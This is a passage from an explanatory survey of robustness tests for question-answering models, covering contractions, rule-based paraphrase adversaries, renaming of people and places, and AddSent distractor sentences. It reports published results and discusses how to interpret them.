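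A contraction changes the tokens the model receives. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) compares 14 tokenizers, several of which handle contractions by fixed rules. GPT-2's tokenizer always splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the GPT-4o and BLOOM tokenizers can keep it whole if it is common enough. The multilingual BERT tokenizer splits at punctuation, so "he'll" becomes "he", an apostrophe and "ll". Likewise, "isn't" becomes "isn", an apostrophe and "t", so the model has to recognise the negation without the word "not".

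As with typos, an edit inside the answer span can lower the score of a correct answer. If the quotation "it is finished" becomes "it's finished", a model that copies the right span gets an F1 of 0.4, because SQuAD's scoring removes the apostrophe and the two answers share only the word "finished".

### Searching for rules that change answers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) give the clearest figures for contractions, although they did not set out to study them. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* describes their program, which looks for small rewordings that make a model fail. Like CheckList, which the three published with Wu two years later, the program needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

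The program first paraphrases a question by translating it into French and Portuguese and back into English. It puts the paraphrases to the model and keeps those that change the answer. It also scores how close each paraphrase x′ is to the original question x:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

P(x′|x) is the probability that the translation system turns x into x′, and P(x|x) is the probability that it returns the original. The score has to divide the first by the second because, when a question has many good paraphrases, the system splits the probability among them and each gets a low value. If the system returns the original with probability 0.02 and a paraphrase with probability 0.01, the paraphrase scores 0.5.

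Ribeiro and colleagues accepted a paraphrase as equivalent if it scored at least 0.0008, a threshold they derived from crowdworkers' judgements. This is lenient, since a paraphrase can pass even if the system assigns it only 1/1,250 of the original's probability. They call an equivalent paraphrase that changes the model's answer a "semantically equivalent adversary".

The program then turns individual failures into general rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" alters the answer, the smallest rule replaces "what" with "which". That rule would also produce "Which is he doing?", so the program tries versions that include the neighbouring word or its part of speech, such as "what" plus a noun. It discards any rule whose rewrites are equivalent to the original questions in less than 90% of cases, according to its own score. It then builds a short list from the remaining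 rules, each time adding the one that causes the most failures not already covered.

Finally, people read the list and reject bad rules. For a model that answers questions about images, 26 people with graduate training in the field accepted an average of 8.7 rules out of 20. One of the rejected rules changed "Where are the water bottles?" to "Where is the water bottles?" Ribeiro and colleagues do not report a similar check of their reading-comprehension rules, which they present as illustrations.

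Those rules came from tests on BiDAF, the older model that also appears in NoiseQA. The last column gives the share of BiDAF's correct answers that became wrong.

| Rule | Edited question | Answer before and after | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract "is" after "what", "who" or "whom" | What's the oncorhynchus also called? | "chum salmon", then "keta" | 1% (70 answers) |
| Replace "what" and a present-tense verb with "what's" | What's the NASUWT? | "Trade unions", then "Teachers in Wales" | 2% |
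| Replace "what" with "which" before a noun | Which health problem did Tesla have in 1879? | "nervous breakdown", then "relations" | 1% |
| Put "so" before "what" and a verb | So what was Ghandi's work called? | "Satyagraha", then "Civil Disobedience" | 2% |
| Put "and" before "what" and a past-tense verb | And what did Tesla develop in 1887? | "an induction motor", then "laboratory" | 2% |
| Double the question mark | How long is the Rhine?? | "1,230 km", then "more than 1,050,000" | 3% (202 answers) |

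The second rule also covers "what has". When "What has been the result of this publicity?" became "What's been the result of this publicity?", BiDAF's answer changed from "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to "teacher misconduct". The new answer is wrong because the publicity led to the scrutiny, not the misconduct. Its F1 against the old answer is still 0.57.

But the rule as written applies to any third-person singular verb in the present tense. It would turn "What causes precipitation to fall?" into "What's precipitation to fall?", which is nonsense. The program's filter accepts a rule if up to 10% of its edits are bad, so edits like this may account for some of the 2%. The 1% for the narrower rule is a safer estimate of the effect of contraction alone.

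Both figures include questions that the rule never touched in the denominator, so neither is a failure rate in CheckList's sense. Nie points out that if only 2.2% of the questions contain "color", a rule replacing it with "colour" could flip 2.2% of all answers by changing the answer every time it applied. The 70 flips came from roughly 7,000 correct answers. If the rule could contract a phrase in 700 of those questions, the failure rate would be 10%, close to the 11.6% that BERT-large later showed for letter swaps. The count also leaves out wrong answers that changed.

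In the tests on images, contracting "who is", "what has" and similar phrases flipped 3.3% of the model's correct answers, and contracting phrases such as "where is" flipped 2.1%. Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained the model on its original data plus copies edited by four rules, including both contraction rules. Together, the four rules flipped 12.6% of correct answers before retraining and 1.4% afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. The model probably made most of these errors because it had seen too few questions in these forms.

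### Current language models

BiDAF is far weaker than the language models of 2026, and there are few published results for contractions alone on these newer models. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, lists contraction among 68 edits for language models. A separate edit drops apostrophes, which can turn "it's" into the different word "its". But Tran evaluates the software, not the models, and gives no failure rate for either edit.

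Other tools combine contractions with harsher edits. The standard robustness mix in HELM, as Stanford CRFM documents it, contracts the text, lowercases it, adds misspellings and changes the spacing. A ready-made attack in TextAttack combines contraction and expansion with changes to names, numbers and places. It has to block repeated edits to the same word because contraction and expansion could otherwise undo each other endlessly. If a model fails under either combination, the contraction may not be the cause.

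Altıntaş and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect. They trained 14 small models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on easy questions without passages. The models lost on average 24% of their original accuracy when English questions were altered by contractions, inflections or derived words. This figure combines contractions with the other two kinds of change, which can alter a sentence much more. The average loss was 24% for the six models whose tokenizers always split off common endings such as "'ll" and 23% for the six whose tokenizers may keep them attached, so these results don't suggest that splitting does much harm.

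Larger changes of wording can affect newer models. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) covers 15 models and 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words, a common issue in legal interpretation. Models gave the same judgement across all nine phrasings of a question in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This doesn't show that their answers varied erratically, because one phrasing that reliably pushed models towards the opposite answer would be enough to produce the result. It also doesn't show how models respond to contractions, which change a question far less than rephrasing it does.

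### Rare failures on mild edits

One verified failure after a correct contraction is better evidence that a model depends on exact wording than one failure on a question full of typos. The contraction removes no information and makes the question no harder to read. If typos in 40% of the words change the model's answer, a person might have misread the question too.

A low failure rate can still be less informative than a high one, because invalid edits may account for all of it. Suppose a lookup table garbles 10 questions out of 1,000 and the model changes its answer to all 10. The failure rate is 1%, and every failure may be due to the garbled wording. If typos change 120 answers and 30 of those edits are invalid, 90 failures remain. The tester should read every failure on a mild edit, which is usually feasible because there are few of them.

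Small samples can miss the problem. If contractions change 1% of answers, a test on 100 questions has a 37% chance of finding no failures. Some language models also generate words partly at random, so they may give different answers to the same question. Asking each unchanged question twice shows how often this happens. If repetition alone changes 1% of answers, a 1% failure rate is little evidence that the contractions caused the changes.

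Net accuracy can also hide the effect. In early results from a larger study, Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "its" and "it's", in school science questions. Each model's accuracy hardly changed, although about fifty of its answers did. This edit introduces an error, unlike a proper contraction, but in a contraction test, right answers that become wrong could likewise be offset by wrong answers that become right.

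Harsher edits are more useful for comparing models, since it takes far fewer questions to detect a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20% than between 1% and 2%. To estimate harm in use, the tester also has to know how often people write each form. If half of all questions contain a contraction and 2% of those fail, 1% of all questions are affected. An edit that breaks 20% of answers but resembles only 2% of real questions affects 0.4% of all questions.

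## Replacing the names of people and places

A new name changes whom or what the text is about, unlike a contraction, which changes no facts. But a reader can still answer the question if the program changes the name everywhere. Readers often meet unfamiliar names, so a model should be able to handle them too.

Suppose a program changes "Newcomen" to "Hartley" in the invented passage "Thomas Newcomen built the engine in 1712." The question "When did Newcomen build the engine?" becomes "When did Hartley build the engine?", and the answer is still "1712", so this is an ordinary invariance test. The question "Who built the engine?" contains no name and keeps its wording, but its answer has to change from "Thomas Newcomen" to "Thomas Hartley", so it needs an answer-tracking edit.

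One rule covers both cases. If f is the model, x is the question with its passage, and σ is the renaming, the model passes when

f(σ(x)) = σ(f(x))

After the tester replaces names in the text, the model's new answer must match its original answer with the same replacements made. An answer such as "1712" contains no names, so it must stay the same. The tester still doesn't need an answer key.

The program has to replace a full name before any shorter name it contains. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), which looks for suppressed knowledge in language models, uses questions about the Harry Potter books and replaces "Hermione Granger" before "Hermione". The opposite order would produce a hybrid such as "Clara Granger". Each character also needs a different new name. If Anna and Beth both became Clara, a reader could no longer tell who did what, and nobody could reverse the change. *Honeyed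 Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models detect mock politeness, uses a program to check that every replacement is reversible.

### Four steps and three kinds of name

The fullest figures on name swaps come from Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*. They renamed only answers, so all their edits are answer-tracking. Their program works in four steps:

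1. A name recognizer marks the names in the passage, and the program keeps the questions whose answer contains a person, an organization, or a place such as a city, state or country.
2. The program finds the replaceable parts of the name. It splits a person's name into first and last name, for example, and classes the first name as male, female or neutral.
3. It draws a replacement of the same kind, such as a country for a country.
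4. It writes the new name over the old one throughout the passage, the question and the expected answer.

The new names came from three sources. Some were answers to other questions in the same test set, such as "Michael". Others came from databases of real names, including American records of first names and surnames and a list of the world's countries, states and cities. The rest were random letters with the same length and capitalization as the original name, such as "Uqlcs". The table gives BERT's exact-match score for all three types of answer together, averaged over five random draws of names and three training runs.

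| Names in the answers | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| From the same test set | 78.7 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| From databases | 78.8 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random strings | 76.9 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

On SQuAD, BERT lost 2.4 points with database names and 4.3 with random strings. On TriviaQA it lost 23.0 and 48.0.

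Yan and colleagues also counted "wrong entity" errors, in which the model's answer shares no word with the correct one. These made up 69.0% of BERT's errors on the original TriviaQA questions and 86.8% when random strings replaced the names. Errors also became more common, so BERT gave an entirely wrong answer to about 18% of all questions before the edit and 65% after it. In most of the new failures, then, BERT chose text from the wrong part of the passage rather than just cutting the right name short.

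Replacing place names lowered scores the most. With database names, BERT's exact match on TriviaQA questions about places fell from 76.4 to 40.1, a loss of 36.3 points, compared with 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organizations. On HotpotQA, the loss was 11.9 points for places and only 2.3 for people. Yan and colleagues suggest that training data contains too few place names for models to learn to recognize new ones. TriviaQA's training set has about 12,000 place names, against 54,000 names of people. Consistent with this explanation, a separate name recognizer that they trained on SQuAD passages recognized 84.4% of the original place answers but only 43.2% of the replacements from the database.

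Some of these losses may come from faulty edits. Yan and colleagues checked 30 TriviaQA questions by hand for each type of answer. Depending on the type, the program found the replaceable parts correctly in 86.7% to 93.3% of questions and replaced every mention in 86.7% to 96.7%. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 81% of the edits for person answers were right in both respects. A missed mention gives one person two names, which could mislead a careful reader as well as a model. Because the samples were small, a result of 26 correct out of 30 (86.7%) is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 95%.

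Faulty edits can't fully explain the variation in scores. The program misses the same mentions whichever name it inserts, but BERT's score on TriviaQA ranges from 25.4 to 59.0 depending on the name.

### Remembered facts and unfamiliar spellings

Renaming can lower a model's score in two ways. The model can no longer use facts it memorized about the original person or place, and the new name may be unlike anything in its training data. To separate these effects, Yan and colleagues replaced names with others from the same test set. These resemble the training data about as closely as the originals do, so the loss they cause comes mostly from losing the memorized facts, and any further loss with other kinds of names comes from their unfamiliarity. On TriviaQA, BERT lost 14.4 points with names from the same test set. It lost another 8.6 with database names, or another 33.6 with random strings.

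SpanBERT, a relative of BERT trained to fill in whole stretches of hidden text rather than scattered tokens, handled random strings in place of names much better than RoBERTa did. Both models scored about 79 on the original TriviaQA questions, and both lost 10.8 points when the replacement names came from the same test set. With random strings, SpanBERT scored 51.9 and RoBERTa 35.6. SpanBERT apparently relied on remembered facts just as much as RoBERTa, but handled strange spellings better. Using a larger BERT didn't help in the same way, since its lead over the smaller one was 2.9 points on the original TriviaQA questions and 2.5 with random strings.

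Since training a model to fill in hidden spans of text seemed to help, Yan and colleagues continued SpanBERT's pretraining with several ways of hiding text. Only one method, which hid a whole name half of the time and a random span the other half, gave consistent gains on both SearchQA and TriviaQA. It raised the TriviaQA score from 51.9 to 55.5 when names were replaced with random strings, and the SearchQA score from 57.9 to 59.3 when they were replaced with names from a database. The SQuAD score with database names fell from 84.9 to 84.3. Some of the gains were not statistically significant, so the method helps modestly at best.

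*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) goes further and replaces names with placeholders throughout the pretraining text, so that the model learns few facts about named things. The resulting models answer questions little better than chance without a passage, even though the name recognizer missed 10% to 13% of the names.

The people's names in the database were American, so Yan and colleagues repeated the test with names from other countries and languages, written in the Latin alphabet. The table gives exact-match scores on TriviaQA questions about people.

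| Origin of the names | BERT | RoBERTa | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.6 | 66.1 | 69.1 |
| French-speaking countries | 56.1 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| India | 51.9 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| Arabic-speaking countries | 48.8 | 61.8 | 66.2 |
| China | 44.8 | 63.0 | 65.2 |

BERT scored 9.8 points lower with Chinese names than with American ones, and SpanBERT scored 3.9 points lower. The passages and questions were otherwise the same, so a user asking about someone with a Chinese name would get worse answers. Among American first names, neither popularity nor gender ambiguity made a noticeable difference.

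### African names in SQuAD

Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, extended the test to African names. They used SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage does not answer. About 90% of its most frequent city and country names were European or American. To create a new dataset, AfriSQuAD2, their program replaced people, organizations, cities, countries, nationalities and other locations with African names from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Unlike Yan and colleagues, who renamed only the answers, they renamed everything the recognizer found.

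| Model | Exact match on SQuAD 2.0 | Exact match on AfriSQuAD2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 88.07 | 84.14 | −3.93 |
| DeBERTa-base | 83.84 | 80.32 | −3.52 |
| RoBERTa-large | 85.08 | 81.60 | −3.48 |
| RoBERTa-base | 80.35 | 78.05 | −2.30 |
| BERT-large | 80.83 | 79.29 | −1.54 |
| BERT-base | 75.57 | 74.42 | −1.15 |

In Siro and Ajayi's results, the new names lowered the large version's score more than the base version's in all three model families. This suggests the opposite of their conclusion that large models are less affected. The large models still scored higher after the change, but only because they had started with higher scores.

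BERT-large lost only 1.54 points overall because a gain on unanswerable questions partly offset a larger loss on answerable ones. Its exact match fell from 79.41 to 71.50 on questions with an answer in the passage and rose from 82.25 to 87.06 on questions without one. The unfamiliar names probably made BERT-large label more questions unanswerable, which lowered its score on the first group and raised it on the second. In a sample of 100 questions that Siro and Ajayi examined, BERT-large had wrongly labeled 40% of the answerable ones as unanswerable.

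Siro and Ajayi compared types of name by leaving one type at a time unchanged. Keeping the original organizations brought BERT-large back to 80.61, almost its original score, while keeping the original cities lowered it further, to 78.54. They conclude that people, organizations and other locations are the hardest types. But those are also the most common types in the test set, so their program changed more of them. The differences are small, around one point, and are weak evidence against Yan and colleagues' finding that each question about a place is harder.

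### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

If models rely on what they have memorized about a name, they should sometimes give the memorized answer even when the passage has a different one. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One passage begins "The United States declared war on Germany", and the question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?" When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage but did not change the question, the model still answered "Germany".

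They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of edited questions for which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time, the ratio is 20 / 70, or about 29%. The ratio excludes answers that are neither the original nor the substitute, so a model can have a low ratio and still give many wrong answers.

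For T5, which generates its own answers, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear in training. Much of what T5 recalled therefore came from its question-answering training rather than from general knowledge of the world. On questions whose answers did appear in training, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion parameters.

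A model that selects its answer from the passage can't output "Germany" once the word is gone. Longpre and colleagues confirmed that such a model had a ratio near zero, but in at least 15% of cases it picked neither the original answer nor the substitute. BERT's wrong-entity errors in Yan and colleagues' tests may have happened the same way, with the model selecting a wrong name from the passage because the one it had learned was gone.

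Replacing a name with another name for the same person could change T5's answer. Longpre and colleagues replaced names with aliases, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", and accepted either form as correct. T5 gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. However, 16 of 40 such answers they sampled were versions of the original name that exact-match scoring counted as wrong.

Longpre and colleagues fixed most of the problem by adding passages with substituted answers to T5's training data. The ratio on the training questions dropped from 29.5% to 2.6%, and exact match on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9 to 40.0.

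"Germany" may not have been a mistake. The question is about a real war, and "Germany" is the true answer. Someone who asks a search assistant about the war would be better off with "Germany", or with a warning that the passage looks wrong. "Taiwan" is right only if the task is to report what the passage says. SQuAD sets that task, but a user of a general language model may not, so a tester should state it explicitly. Yan and colleagues avoided deliberate contradictions, but they renamed only the answer, so a passage could keep a real novel's title and give it an invented author.

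### Whether the TriviaQA questions could still be answered

Another objection is that some of the large losses on TriviaQA and SearchQA may not be the model's fault. For SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, people marked the answer in a passage. TriviaQA and SearchQA automatically matched questions with web text that contained the answer's name, so the text might not show why the answer is correct. Suppose a question asks for a British author, and the passage mentions Jack Higgins without his nationality or profession. A reader who knows of Higgins can answer, but nobody can if the program renames him "Michael Morton".

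Yan and colleagues checked by hand whether the program had replaced the names properly, but not whether a person could still answer the questions. They acknowledge that some passages lack evidence for the answers, but treat this mainly as a fault in the training data. If passages often fail to support the answers, a model learns to pick names it associates with the question instead of using the passage.

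Other work supports that account. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 relied more on memory when they trained it with less relevant passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similar effect at test time: models relied more on memory when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often. But Yan and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind of data, so their results can't separate the effect of bad training from that of unanswerable test questions. They could have separated the two by testing the model trained on TriviaQA on renamed SQuAD passages, or by asking people to answer the renamed TriviaQA questions.

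Their scores show that the objection is only partly right. Any new name keeps the model from using facts it learned about the old one. If that were the only problem, BERT should have done about as badly with "Michael" as with "Uqlcs", but it scored 59.0 with names from the same test set and 25.4 with random strings. A random string also hides whether the name belongs to a person or a place, which may be the only clue left in a passage with little other evidence. Yet SpanBERT reached 51.9 with random strings, so BERT missed many questions that a better model could answer from the same passages.

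The first 14.4 points of BERT's loss on TriviaQA are therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model, since a human reader might have lost many of them too. Most of the next 33.6 points are BERT's own failure. SQuAD is the better guide to how BERT handles passages that contain the evidence, and BERT lost 2 to 4 points on it.

### Swaps that damage the passage

Even if a program replaces every copy of a name, the text can stop making sense. If "Peter" becomes "Laura" in "Anna told Peter that he had won", the pronoun "he" no longer refers to anyone in the sentence. Yan and colleagues guard against this by matching first names by sex. They count a name as male only if the American records show it at least twice as often for men as for women, and treat names without such a majority as neutral.

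Nicknames cause similar damage. A program that changes "William" to "Robert" may leave "Bill" in the next paragraph, so the reader sees two people. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* also replaces aliases and titles that contain names, and uses two language models to review the results without seeing the answers. It still excludes 17 of 525 questions because the renaming could not be repaired or because the answer depended on the name itself.

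Some names also depend on each other. Siro and Ajayi illustrate their method with a passage about the Normans, who gave their name to Normandy, a region in France. In the edited version, the Aremu give their name to Nairobi, which is described as a region in Nigeria but is actually a city in Kenya. The swap also removes the visible connection between "Normans" and "Normandy", because "Aremu" and "Nairobi" don't resemble each other.

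In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) avoid such breaks by renaming related things together. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They start from a network of facts instead of finished text, so their program can look up which names belong together.

Swapping place names can make a passage factually wrong even when it stays grammatical. For example, changing "London" to "Manchester" can put Manchester on the Thames. A question about the date of a fire there still has the same answer, and a reader will probably ignore the error. But if the question is "Which river flows through Manchester?", the answer is "the Thames" according to the passage and "the Irwell" in reality. A tester can drop questions that involve the false fact, or use an invented city, which avoids the contradiction but brings back the problem of unfamiliar names.

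### Renamed people and places in large language models

Large language models are trained on far more text than BERT, so they may remember the test text itself as well as the names in it. Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini old detective stories and asked who was guilty. The stories are out of copyright and widely discussed, so their solutions were probably in the models' training data. When Gupta swapped all the characters' names, accuracy dropped noticeably. It dropped less when the new names belonged to Harry Potter characters or film stars. The abstract attributes the losses to famous names, but in the results section accuracy is higher with famous names than after the full swap.

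Gu and colleagues tested how much the remembered facts help models. They generated two collections of documents with the same facts and sentences, one about real people and places and the other with invented names and shifted dates. Their 1,200 questions each require facts from several documents. Without any documents, six models, including GPT-5-mini, scored an F1 of about 20 on the real versions and almost 0 on the invented ones. When the models received ten documents that included all the necessary ones, they did as well or even better on the invented versions. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models' memories of the real world had interfered.

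Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result in *MemoReason*. They made ten fictitious versions of the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, replacing names, numbers and dates under rules that kept events in order and totals correct. GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in arithmetic problems, and *MemoReason* adapts that method to long passages. Some answers changed with the edit, and others stayed the same. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for three of the nine models, all of them small and open.

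| Model | Reasoning, answer changes | Reasoning, answer stays | Copying from the passage, answer changes | Copying from the passage, answer stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −8.1 | −3.2 | −9.3 | −1.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0 | −3.3 | −7.0 | −2.2 |

All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on the reasoning questions whose answers changed. The three models in the table showed no significant losses when they only had to copy an unchanged answer from the passage. A tester who ran only ordinary invariance tests on simple questions would have found almost no losses. The comparison is not exact, because the two sets of questions were different and those with changing answers may have been harder in other ways.

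Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the models were giving the real answer from memory, as T5 had done with "Germany", and found that they rarely were. Familiar names and numbers seem to make the reasoning easier without supplying the answer.

The two studies' different source texts may explain their results. Gu and colleagues' documents were newly written in both versions, whereas the real passages in *MemoReason* come directly from Wikipedia and were very likely in the models' training data. Some of the loss in *MemoReason* may come from losing a familiar text, and some from the new numbers. Careless editing is an unlikely cause, because fifteen people spent about 200 hours checking the passages and questions, and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs that a language model had drafted.

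Changing names can lower a model's accuracy even when the answer doesn't depend on them. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* tested five models on 508 multiple-choice questions about scenes, renaming the characters but keeping the dialogue and relationships intact. Four of the models lost between 3.54 and 9.74 points on average, with the largest loss in Qwen3.8-Max, a large current model. The fifth kept its accuracy. It is hard to say which property of the new names caused the losses, because a swap can change a name's spelling, tokens, frequency, gender cues and cultural associations all at once, as *CineSubBench* (2026) notes about film characters.

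A system that retrieves documents can also fail by not finding the right ones. When Gu and colleagues' models had to search for their documents in a single step, the advantage of real names returned. For GPT-5-mini, this advantage was 4.0 points larger than it was with no documents. The search software, which relied on a language model, found the right documents less often when the names were invented. Letting the models alternate between searching and reasoning reduced the advantage but did not remove it.

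Replacing names with placeholders can lower scores even more. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, replaced each name with a label and a number, so that every "London" in a text became the same numbered location. The paper reports in one place that five models lost 22 to 47 points on a test that requires answers from retrieved documents, and in another that most of them lost 30 to 60. Part of the loss may come from names that the anonymizing program missed. It found about 91% of the names it should have replaced, so a city could become a numbered label in the question but remain "London" in the document. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymized made no clear difference.

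## Adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage

Typos, contractions and new names change words already in the text. A program can also add an irrelevant sentence to the passage and leave the question and the rest of the passage unchanged. The original answer is still there, so the model should still find it.

The difficulty of this test depends on the added sentence, called a distractor. Suppose the passage is about the Newcomen engine and the question is "When did Newcomen build the engine?" Adding a random sentence, such as "The museum opens at nine on weekdays", tests whether the model tolerates extra text. Adding "Hartley built the pump in 1745", which resembles an answer but is about another person and another machine, tests whether the model can tell an answer from a near miss. A model can handle one kind well and the other badly. CheckList's random sentences changed 9.8% of BERT-large's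 answers, and near misses cause far more failures.

### How AddSent builds a near miss

The best-known test of near misses is in Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They suspected that many models answered SQuAD questions by finding a sentence that shared words with the question and picking a phrase of the right type from it. This usually works on SQuAD, so ordinary accuracy can't show whether a model does more than this.

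Their program, AddSent, writes a sentence that would mislead such a model. It works in four steps, shown here with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list covering 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
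3. It combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, which gives up to five versions of the sentence. Three other workers then remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

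AddSent then adds each approved version to the end of the passage in turn, puts the question to the model, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. If S is the set of approved sentences for a question q with passage p and answer a, the model f gets this score for the question:

min over s in S of F1(f(p + s, q), a)

The AddSent score is the average over all questions. If the workers approve no sentence, the passage stays as it was.

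AddOneSent picks one of the same approved sentences at random instead of searching for the one that produces the worst answer. It never queries the model, so every model gets the same edited passages.

AddAny adds a sequence of words without regard to grammar. It starts with ten random common words and improves them one position at a time. For each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that lowers the model's expected F1 the most. The expected F1 is the average F1 of the model's possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. AddAny needs those probabilities because a new word may make the right answer less likely without changing the model's final answer. A variant called AddCommon tries only common words.

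### What the sentences did to the models of 2017

Jia and Liang drew 1,000 questions at random from SQuAD's development set. They developed the programs on four systems: single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and of another model, Match-LSTM. An ensemble combines the predictions of several copies of a model. The table gives the four systems' F1 scores.

| Text added to the passage | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
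|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

AddAny reduced the average F1 of these four models to 6.7. Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve other published models that they had not used during development. Across all sixteen models, AddSent reduced the average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4, and AddOneSent reduced it to 46.6.

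The added sentences also changed how the models ranked. The ReasoNet ensemble, which scored highest on ordinary questions, fell from 81.1 to 39.4. A single Mnemonic Reader model fell from 78.5 to 46.6, the highest AddSent score of the sixteen models. Jia and Liang suggest that the Mnemonic Reader was better at connecting distant parts of a passage, so it could gather more evidence for the right answer.

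AddAny's score of 6.7 is the most dramatic result but the least informative about how models read in general, because its word sequences worked mainly on the system they were built for. Sequences built to mislead the single BiDAF reduced that model's F1 to 4.8, but the single Match-LSTM still scored 58.4 on them. AddSent's sentences transferred much better. Those chosen for the single BiDAF reduced its F1 to 34.3 and the single Match-LSTM's to 32.7. AddSent's near misses evidently exploited a weakness that the models shared, while AddAny mostly exploited quirks of one model.

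### Human readers

A test like this is fair only if people can still answer the questions. Jia and Liang showed each passage and question to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer.

| Text added to the passage | Human F1 | Average F1 of the sixteen models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| AddOneSent | 89.2 | 46.6 |
| AddSent | 79.5 | 36.4 |

People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, partly because of how it is scored. AddSent counts only the worst result from up to five versions of each passage, and a different group of workers may have answered each version. People make occasional slips, so their score would fall even if five groups answered the same unedited question and only the worst answer counted. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because it gives people one attempt per question, as the ordinary test does. On AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost 28.8.

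The human errors support this explanation. When people answered a question correctly before the edit and wrongly after it, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence. The rest were probably ordinary mistakes.

AddSent also gives a model up to five chances to fail, so its score measures the worst case. AddOneSent better estimates the harm from a single near-miss sentence.

Jia and Liang also checked for invalid edits in 100 randomly chosen failures of the BiDAF ensemble on AddSent, since invalid edits are most likely to be found among failures. They found one added sentence that a reader could take as an answer to the question. In that sentence, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which barely changed the meaning. Seven other sentences had small grammatical errors. Even if the true rate of invalid edits were 5%, which a sample of this size can't rule out,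 they would explain very little of the loss.

### Where the wrong answers came from

When one of the four main systems gave the exact right answer before the edit and a wrong one after it, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. In one example, the system had to name "the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII", and the passage included the fact that John Elway won that game at age 38. The BiDAF ensemble answered "John Elway" at first, but answered "Jeff Dean" after AddSent added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". The added sentence has a different number and a different event, and it doesn't mention anyone's age.

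In 75 of the 100 failures that Jia and Liang categorized, the added sentence contained a different name from the one in the question. In 33 it contained an antonym of a word in the question, and in 17 it contained a different number or date. Some sentences had more than one of these changes. The models often ignored the words that made the sentence irrelevant.

Jia and Liang found two patterns in the questions that models continued to answer correctly, and both fit the idea that models were matching words:

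- The question often shared a phrase with the original passage. Among the BiDAF ensemble's successes, 41.5% of the questions had four consecutive words in common with the passage, compared with 21.0% among its failures.
- The question was often short. Among the successes, 32.7% of the questions had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% among the failures. Changing one word of a short question can remove most of the resemblance, while a long question keeps many words in common with the added sentence.

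The models seem to have chosen whichever sentence looked more like the question. AddCommon complicates this explanation, because it lowered the four models' average F1 to 46.1 without deliberately using words from the question. But AddCommon searched for words that would mislead each model, so this result doesn't show that ordinary irrelevant text would also lower F1.

### Why Jia and Liang call this overstability

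When a model fails an AddSent test, its answer changes even though the expected answer stays the same. Jia and Liang describe this fault as overstability, although it sounds like oversensitivity.

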